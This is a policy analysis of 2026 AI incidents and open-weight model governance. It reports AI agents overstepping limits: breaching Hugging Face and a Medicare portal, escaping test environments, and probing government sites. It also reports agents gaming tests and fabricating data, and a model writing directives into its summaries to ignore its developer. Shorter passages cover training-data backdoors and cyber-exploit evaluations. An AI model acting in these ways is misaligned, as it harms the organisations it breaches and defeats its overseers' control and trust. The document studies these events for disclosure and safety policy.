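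OpenAI offered a different remedy, trusted access for vetted defenders, and by 21 July it had added Hugging Face to its programme for cybersecurity. Vetting lets the provider identify who is making a request, which the filter could not do. Adding Hugging Face earlier would have helped more, because the agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and a company that applies during an attack may not be approved until after the damage is done.

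Trusted access also requires a victim to send its evidence to the provider. In July that evidence included credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were. A defender can reduce both problems by getting vetted in advance and keeping an open-weight model for the most sensitive material. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's business is distributing open models, but the July log analysis is good evidence for at least a modest version of his claim.

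### How long victims and the public waited

OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach quickly once it knew. Other incidents took longer to come out, and outsiders often revealed them first.

In June, an OpenAI agent got past the access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.

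From mid-May, OpenAI agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* recounts a later New York Times report that agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Researchers at Transluce said one agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site.

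Anthropic announced its own incidents, in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the real systems of other organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates the tests back to April and the announcement to 30 July. Hindustan Times names Google among the developers whose agents have been involved in such incidents, but gives no date or victim.

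| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the victim | When the public heard | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after it began | 20 or 21 July | 16 July, after 5 days; OpenAI's role on 21 July, after 10 | Victim |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | Not given | 10 September, 10 to 15 weeks later | September | Victim, apparently |
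| German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May, for about 2 months | Weeks before the press report, according to Reuters | Not given | Early September, over 3 months after it began | Press |
| US government sites (OpenAI) | Summer | During its review after the July breach | In the weeks before the press report | September | Press |
| Tests at Anthropic | From April | Not given | Not given | 30 July, 3 to 4 months after the first | Developer |
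| Google | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Outsiders reported all four OpenAI cases before OpenAI did. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* mentions another, an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, which OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it. Anthropic did better in this respect, although it made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, when every laboratory had reason to expect questions.

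The longest delays are hard to judge without knowing when OpenAI discovered the incidents. If it first learned of the Medicare incident on 9 September, it told Australia promptly but had failed to monitor adequately. If it knew in July, it left the portal's operator for weeks without the warning it needed to check its own records. Sam Altman said OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was dealing with the most severe first. That is a sensible way to order public reports, but a private warning to a victim can be two paragraphs long and doesn't have to wait for a full investigation.

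Victims may also want to keep incidents quiet. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations and lets each decide whether and when to go public, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian summary of BBC reporting. This policy is reasonable because some organisations may have a weakness to fix first, but it means that nobody can count the incidents from public announcements.

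### OpenAI's reporting scheme

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Another model looked for exposed access keys in public code and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones.

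OpenAI described these as an initial set rather than a full account, and warned that they did not show how often such behaviour occurs. It also started a voluntary scheme for reporting future incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12.
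- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, with no fixed limit.

An employee who thinks the reviewers wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may publish an early notice while it is still investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

The scheme is better than deciding each case from scratch, and it would have given employees who knew about the German wiki a formal way to raise it. Reuters reported that executives had pressed staff to keep quiet about that incident. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, and said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared. Under the new scheme, reviewers could still decide not to disclose such an incident for the same reason.

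The fixed deadlines also apply mostly to milder cases. The third track is generally for complex incidents involving other organisations, and OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face breach there. In July, OpenAI announced its role in that breach within a day of discovering it, faster than the scheme now requires for any incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that European rules set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but to regulators, not the public.

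### Does publicity punish candour?

A company that reports a failure draws headlines and letters from politicians, and so looks less safe than a rival that hides the same failure. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar complained to OpenAI about the narrow scope of the outside investigation, and he and Representative Pat Ryan asked whether there had been similar cases. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while it was dealing with criticism over the breach. If that is right, the reaction to the breach disclosure may have discouraged OpenAI from disclosing the wiki incident.

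But OpenAI's silence did not protect it from criticism. The agents had left traces on other people's computers, so researchers could find the accounts on the wiki without the company's help. Roughly half of those accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Ryan then said that OpenAI had refused to answer his question about other cases, and promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November.

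The worry about punishment is more serious for failures that stay inside the company. No outsider could have discovered that a model in training invented historical data. In July OpenAI voluntarily described how another internal model had misbehaved and how the company had taken it offline to build new safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised both the response and the disclosure. Critics who want more such reports should do the same and be slow to rank companies by the number of incidents they publish, because a company that looks harder will find more. Regulators could also treat a failure more leniently when the company reports it first.

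However, there is good evidence that hidden failures repeat. By mid-May, OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards on the company's own systems and on the German wiki. One team noticed some of this, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about it, and the agents set up another board and used it to organise the attack. Better communication within OpenAI might have prevented this. Publishing the May observation would have been a clumsier remedy, but the company's own security leaders would have been unlikely to miss it.

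Other developers could have learned from it too. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong since April. If either company had noticed and disclosed its problem in the spring, the other could have checked its own test environments before July. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tests the developers ran, but it is hard to treat each of the 44 as a freak accident.

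A short notice by itself teaches other developers little. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning, which would help to identify the cause. The investigators were able to correct the story about stolen answers because they had 1,300 transcripts. Developers could therefore tell victims and the public the basic facts at once and give the full records to investigators in confidence. Confidentiality would also protect trade secrets and spare developers some embarrassment.

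On the evidence so far, OpenAI can withstand the consequences of being candid. It published its most damaging report on 26 August and was rolling out Astra by 7 September. A smaller company might lose its customers after such a report, so it has more reason to ask for protection before publishing.

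## Kimi K3 and the dispute over open-weight models

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the company's tests. Within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and by October both the American and Chinese governments were considering limits on models like K3.

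### What changes when the weights are public

People who download K3 run it on their own machines, so Moonshot never sees their requests and cannot refuse them. A hospital in Brazil can train its copy further on Portuguese medical notes without sending patients' records abroad, and a university can study the model's internals.

A criminal can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) reviewed the research and found that removing them costs little. K3 had hardly any safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. When British and American government testers asked it to develop exploits and attack a simulated network, its safeguards did not stop it.

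Withdrawing the weights later would have no practical effect, as Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points out in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

But not everyone who can download such a model can run it. The files for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is far too much for a home computer. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can rent enough servers, but most people need a firm to host the model for them. Those firms can refuse customers, so some control remains after release, but only over people who can't get their own servers.

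### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the company had built a platform that switched between several access methods to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5. AI researchers disagreed about whether the dates made the alleged distillation possible.

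Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot presented K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly for most of it, unless the company had some other access to the model.

There is better evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that found it did so in a significant share of answers. A model can also pick up Claude's name from the many Claude conversations on the web. In February, months before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, but the public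 evidence does not show that they came from Fable 5. The Chinese government had dismissed earlier accusations of this kind as groundless.

Distillation matters to the wider dispute because a rival with enough accounts can collect a closed model's answers and use them to copy some of its ability without stealing the weights. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which people had done to extract the model's reasoning. Such measures make copying slower and more expensive, but a company that sells answers can't prevent it entirely.

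Safeguards on the original model may also limit what a copy learns. K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than at ordinary programming, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of them. This is conjecture, and Moonshot may have cared more about programming.

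### Targeted bans and the July letter

The Trump administration prepared to restrict Chinese open-weight models. It preferred banning specific models to banning all of them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Zhou notes that by mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, over the allegations of large-scale distillation.

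A ban on K3 would stop American companies from using it in their products or hosting it for customers. That could protect them from a hidden fault in a foreign model, and it would deny Moonshot business if the company did copy Claude. But it would do little against misuse, because people who use K3 for crime are either already breaking American law or abroad, where they can ignore it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one of these. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, which extends licence requirements to Thailand and four other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company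 to train a successor to K3 on rented machines, but it does not affect the weights already released.

Late in July, 25 companies, investors and foundations published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Dell and Palantir. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, urged lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* sets out the main arguments:

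- Start-ups, researchers and small companies can compete with the large laboratories only if they can get capable models cheaply.
- Researchers all over the world can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards.
- Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.
- Open-source software helped the United States to lead in technology from the 1980s, and open models could do the same.

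The letter's supporters accepted that open weights carry distinct risks, but thought a ban would push development abroad. K3 complicates this argument because the leading open models were already coming from abroad. An American ban on publishing weights would have left China in the lead, while a ban on Chinese models alone might have helped American open developers. The third argument is stronger than it looks, because Anthropic's customers had lost access to their best model in one afternoon six weeks earlier.

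OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign the letter at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, although the New York Times reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both face cheaper Chinese competitors. Most of the letter's supporters also have commercial interests. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run AI themselves, as Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The signatures are poor evidence about safety because companies on both sides have money at stake.

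### China's draft export controls

China can act before its developers release a model, which the United States cannot do. On 16 October the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any of three tests:

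- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

A separate test covers models trained on what China calls "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) treats the data and size tests as one combined condition, but the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal agrees with Akin that size alone can be enough. K3 is over the size limit, but if a model must meet both tests, K3 is covered only if Moonshot trained it on important data.

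The draft would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting tools that find software flaws, which defenders also need, would require only a licence. Foreigners could still use restricted models through Chinese apps and websites. A ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that the rules did not target any country.

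The controls would exempt technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, and exports of other open-source technology could get automatic licences. Moonshot would therefore need a licence to send a new 3-trillion-parameter model to one bank in Singapore, but if it released the same file to the whole world, it might get a licence automatically and the model would then be exempt. This makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to stop rivals from buying Chinese technology privately, but not if it mainly fears misuse. The ministry promised to clear open-source exports as soon as they are filed, though the analyst Alex Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

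The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal. A temporary duty to register such exports has applied since 16 October, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list the licensing of model weights to foreigners as an example. On 5 November, Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which are well over the proposed size limit. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered them first.

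Developers began changing their models before any rules were final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models before releasing them. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. Some of this may have had commercial motives, since Alibaba had already withheld a top model in the spring. But a state that can refuse a licence can influence a release without publishing a rule, much as the US government did with GPT-5.6.

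### Working out the marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for judging what an open release adds. They found that many studies of misuse had shown that a model could help with something harmful without asking how much easier it made the task than a search engine or existing tools would. Their method has six steps. Here it is for criminals who have got into a small company's network and want to use K3 to take it over:

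1. **Identify the threat.** The attackers are criminals with modest skills and money for servers. Their target is a poorly defended company, not an intelligence agency.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** The criminals can already buy hacking tools or hire someone. They can also try closed models, though these have safeguards and the provider may ban them.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** The company can install patches, limit what each employee's account can reach and watch for unusual activity. Many small companies do these things badly.
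4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Testers have to compare success with the open model against success without it.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** The company can use K3 to look for its own weaknesses, if it has somebody to repair them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Readers can then see which facts would change the result.

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two government institutes gave K3 the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used for Claude Mythos Preview. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The institutes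 also tested whether K3 could write exploits for 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. None of its exploits ran the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models achieved this for about 20 of the flaws.

K3 therefore added a moderate risk for companies with weak defences. The test may overstate that risk, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier to attack than most real ones. But the risk could also be higher, because the testers ran only a few attempts, and a criminal who pays for hundreds needs only one to work. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries. That figure doesn't show how much risk open models add, because nobody knows how many of those attacks would have succeeded without the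 model.

The result also depends heavily on what the tester compares the new model with. OpenAI used other open-weight models as one standard before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers first altered the larger model to be as capable in biology as they could make it, since they expected that somebody else might try. The altered model did well on written questions but, like the other models, fell far short of human experts at tasks such as finding the error in a laboratory protocol. Another open-weight model already performed about as well, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

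This was an unusually thorough test for an open release, but a series of developers could each pass it while the total risk kept growing. Suppose attackers succeed 10 percent of the time with the best open model. If each of six new releases adds 5 percentage points, attackers will end up succeeding 40 percent of the time. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected for a similar reason the excuse that somebody else would publish soon anyway. A tester can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, or with a world without open models, as Kapoor and colleagues do in their second step.

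The best experiment on biology also found little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet, or with the internet alone. Over several weeks in a laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed the core series of tasks.

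The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced participants' chances or more than doubled them. The trial is reassuring about complete beginners using AI in the summer of 2025. It did not include trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence for releasing a model like K3.1 Pro.

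### How long restricting a closed model helps

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. K3 fits the newer estimate. It averaged 17 steps in the simulated attack, close to the 16 AISI measured for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released five months before K3.

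Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary more. The research group Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in November 2024 and about three months in October 2025, but it used a different measure the second time. Open models may also seem closer than they are if their developers train them for public tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI as finding a larger gap outside its narrow cyber tasks, and suggests that open models sometimes generalise less well. Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, is now at Anthropic, which gives him an interest in that conclusion.

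The lag between closed and open models limits what one company can achieve by restricting its model. Suppose a company announces on 1 January that its new model can take over corporate networks, and gives it only to vetted defenders. If open developers are 4 to 7 months behind, anyone with enough servers can run an equivalent between May and August. If vetting and setup take two months, the defenders have two to five months left to find flaws, write patches and get people to install them.

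On the same assumption, the head start from Mythos Preview would have run out between 7 August and 7 November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The estimate of the head start is rough because AISI measured the lag from models that were on sale, whereas rivals could not buy Mythos Preview to distil it. No government test has yet shown an open-weight model equal to Mythos Preview. However, IT之家 published results in which K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent on the Chrome exploit test, up from the 32 percent AISI and CAISI had measured for K3 in July. The testers may have scored the two models differently, but such a large rise suggests that defenders should not count on many more months.

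The value of a few months' delay depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders can keep their advantage as long as they always have better models than attackers, since each new closed model gives them another chance to find flaws first. But once an open model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a better closed model in a government laboratory doesn't take that ability away. Restriction then delays the danger once, which helps only if governments use the time for measures such as vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

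To delay the danger for longer than the lag between closed and open models, governments in more than one country would have to restrict open releases as well. The Chinese draft could help if it covered publication, but a purely American restriction on closed models would not. This is the best argument for coordination between the two governments, and a fair argument against restricting American developers alone.

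### Do many eyes make a model safer?

The July letter relied on a principle from open-source software that if enough people read a program, they will find every bug. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich examined whether this holds for AI models. They considered even fully transparent models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Most open-weight developers publish much less.

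| | Published software code | Published model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where the product came from | Users can rebuild the program and compare it bit by bit | Retraining costs a great deal and gives slightly different weights each time |
| Reading it | Programmers write code for other people to understand | Nobody can trace most behaviour to particular weights |
| Repairing a fault | Usually a few changed lines | Quick repairs are unreliable, and retraining is expensive |
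| Skipping the repair | Mostly endangers the person who skips it | Can endanger strangers |

The last difference matters most for misuse. Browser users want a security flaw patched because it puts them at risk. But if researchers find that a model will help someone make a weapon and a safer version is released, the person who wants the weapon keeps the old version, and other users' updates don't protect the victim.

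Reviewers may also miss a deliberate fault, however many of them look for it. A developer or an outsider can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain phrase, by adding only a few documents to the training data. Reviewers can't read trillions of words closely enough to find those documents. Zingg and colleagues also found that attacks developed on an open model sometimes work against closed ones, so people who never use open models may bear some of the risk.

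The paper still finds some use for openness, because much of what surrounds a model is ordinary code, to which the software principle applies. For example, reviewers have found malicious scripts packaged with models on Hugging Face. Regulators can also inspect published training code and hold someone responsible for a bad component. The paper describes the tools of 2026, and better ways to interpret weights would strengthen the case for publishing the weights.

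Open weights have already helped researchers understand a safety problem. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that some gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open-weight Qwen model. Anna Soligo and colleagues then looked inside a smaller Qwen model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that differently trained versions shared an internal pattern, and that suppressing it greatly reduced the bad behaviour. They could not have done this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's customers can't see or change what happens inside it.

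This benefit is real and hard to replace with reports from the developer. But Soligo and colleagues used a model with 14 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of K3. Much safety research needs open weights, but not those of the newest and strongest models. Some behaviour, such as concealing reasoning from monitors, may appear only in stronger models. To allow research on it, a laboratory could give selected researchers access to the internals on its own machines. Defenders who need to keep their evidence private, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2, have a stronger case for having their own copy.

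### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. If this works, the knowledge is missing rather than hidden behind a refusal, so a user can't easily bring it back. Zingg and colleagues list this filtering among the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing documents about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed material. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, so filtering would hinder a novice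 much more than an expert who already has the papers.

Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data from its training. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that on the company's own test of writing exploits, the released model solved 81 percent of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5 percent. The failure rate doubled, but the released model would still be very capable of helping a criminal. In IT之家's published comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so someone who found K3.1 Pro too limited could try that model instead.

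Filtering probably works less well for cyberattacks than for biology. A model can learn to program without reading about biological viruses, but if it understands programs well enough to repair them, it also understands how they break. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Developers may have a reason to keep the details of their filters secret, since someone who knows exactly what a filter looks for can write poisoned documents that get past it.

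Filtering seems clearly worth doing in biology, where it hinders honest users little. It is a modest improvement for cybersecurity, and developers can add other safeguards. For example, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, it warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This gave them a small head start, as Anthropic had tried to do, without Z.ai keeping the model closed.

### Price, power and the next model

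Many users choose open models because they are cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. These prices are a third lower than K3's and lower than those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Other firms can host the same weights and charge less than Moonshot, but those that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting need a separate agreement under its licence. The low price also helps attackers. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that open models cost much less to run than closed ones of similar cyber ability.

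Customers have responded to the prices. *State of AI* (2025), an analysis by OpenRouter of traffic on its service, through which programmers buy access to many models, found that open-weight models accounted for about a third of the text it processed by late 2025. Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent of a week's traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter attracts people who compare models and prices, so these shares are much higher than those in the market as a whole, but open models are probably gaining there too.

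The shift weakens the few American companies that sell the best closed models, as advocates of openness hoped, but it also gives power to a few Chinese companies. Webster wrote in July that Chinese laboratories provided nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models. An Indian software company that builds its product on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, can keep its copy of the model. But models become outdated quickly, and if Alibaba keeps withholding its flagship or Beijing refuses a licence, the company will be left with an old model while its competitors buy new ones.

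Having a model's weights also doesn't give users the means to build the next model. Zingg and colleagues point out that a country needs chips, data centres, electricity and trained people to do that, and that obtaining a model is often the easiest part. More developers in more countries would spread the power further. In November the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week as K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Nvidia is pooling data and computing power with several smaller developers to build open models. These projects still depend on a handful of organisations that can pay for a large training run and are willing to give away the result.

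## A proposal to publish nearly all frontier research

*AI 2040* (2026), a scenario of the coming years with policy proposals, comes from Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. It proposes that companies publish nearly all of their research on the most capable systems as they do it, but lock the weights inside guarded data centres. Most open-weight developers do the reverse, publishing a model's weights but saying much less about how they trained it. In his earlier essay, Kokotajlo had asked for much less openness, mainly test scores, safety cases and access for outside researchers.

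An older line of research suggests that openness can increase risk. In 2013 three researchers at Oxford modelled a race to build AI and found that the teams took more risks when they knew more about each other. The plan and the model can both be right only if governments enforce limits on what companies build.

### A treaty that does not rely on trust

The group's plan, called Plan A, starts from a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and make it safer, which each government would check that the other was keeping. No such deal exists, and one company could not adopt the plan alone, because its rivals would read its research and publish nothing in return.

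The AI Futures Project sets three conditions for any transparency scheme. Both governments must be able to see how the other side uses its AI chips. The weights must be safe from the best state spies, since a stolen model would speed up secret projects and make misuse easier. Ordinary customers must also keep their access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results. The group then compares four regimes:

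| Regime | What may leave the research data centre | New training runs? | Can outsiders judge a safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results | Yes | Very well |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, and the researchers themselves | Yes | Depends on what the governments remove |
| Algorithmic security | No research findings | Yes | No |
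| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research stops | No | There are no new ones to judge |

In the first three regimes, the weights of finished models also travel to other guarded data centres that serve customers.

Algorithmic security would be very hard on the people involved. A good training method is often short enough to memorise, so researchers and auditors would have to stay on the site and could not tell anyone outside what they had learned. Even a written report could contain a hidden message. A shutdown is simpler to police because inspectors only need to count chips and visit buildings. In the scenario, governments impose one for about six months in 2029. The group treats a lasting shutdown as part of a separate plan and recommends total research transparency for Plan A.

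### Public research and locked weights

The recommended regime uses two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run finished models for customers. Anyone can send them a request, but they can return only the output of an approved model. Companies train models and run experiments in research data centres, which they still own but which are grouped on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to record what happens there.

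These records go into three databases:

- **The opaque internal database** holds the weights, the numbers inside a model while it works, some of the training data and some of the training settings. Nobody can view these directly, including the company's own staff.
- **The transparent internal database** holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write down. People inside the security boundary can read it directly.
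- **The public database** holds a copy of everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, and anyone can read it.

Under the proposal, a doctoral student in Nairobi who suspects that a new training method teaches models to hide their mistakes could buy computing time inside the research data centre and test several half-trained versions of the model, just as a company researcher could. She could also ask an AI system to search the internal records and write her a short report, all without seeing the weights. Her request and the results would go into the public database, where regulators, journalists and the company's rivals could read them.

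To make the weights harder to steal, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auctions this capacity. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, so a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 16 days to send them. A thief who disguised them as ordinary results and used a twentieth of the connection would need less than a year. The limit gives people time to notice a theft, but it can't protect the weights by itself.

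The rules for using a model depend on the task. AI systems that work on AI research must stay inside the research data centres under special controls. Those that help with other dangerous work, such as designing chips or studying pandemics, run in the inference data centres, which must record everything these systems do. Guards carry the recordings to the research data centres, where safety researchers can study them. Chatbots and most business tools face lighter rules, and some may run without keeping any records, but only if they use models behind the frontier. A law firm that wants no record of its clients' questions would therefore have to use an older model.

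### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, compared with 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. It calls these figures very rough and, because its members are not security experts, would like such experts to make better ones. The 67 percent figure is not higher partly because some progress comes from better training data, which can stay in the opaque database.

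These estimates make filtered transparency seem a poor compromise, since it would still leak nearly half of the progress while hiding much of the evidence from the public. They are weaker evidence against algorithmic security, which would leak almost four-fifths less than total transparency. The group rejects algorithmic security mainly because it doubts that anyone can protect ideas from a determined state, and because the public would have to trust the few people with access to the research. The estimates also probably understate how much total transparency would help secret projects, because they leave out timing. A method that leaks after two years helps a secret project much less than one that is public on the first day.

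Leaked methods could also help a secret project avoid detection. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 100,000 chips and inspectors can reliably find any hidden site with more than 20,000. If published research makes training ten times as efficient, the same run needs only 10,000 chips and the inspectors may miss it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore want the two governments to slow the search for better methods and get most improvement from larger training runs, which are easier to detect. If a simple and much more efficient method remains undiscovered, as some critics expect, the rest of the plan is safe only if this part works.

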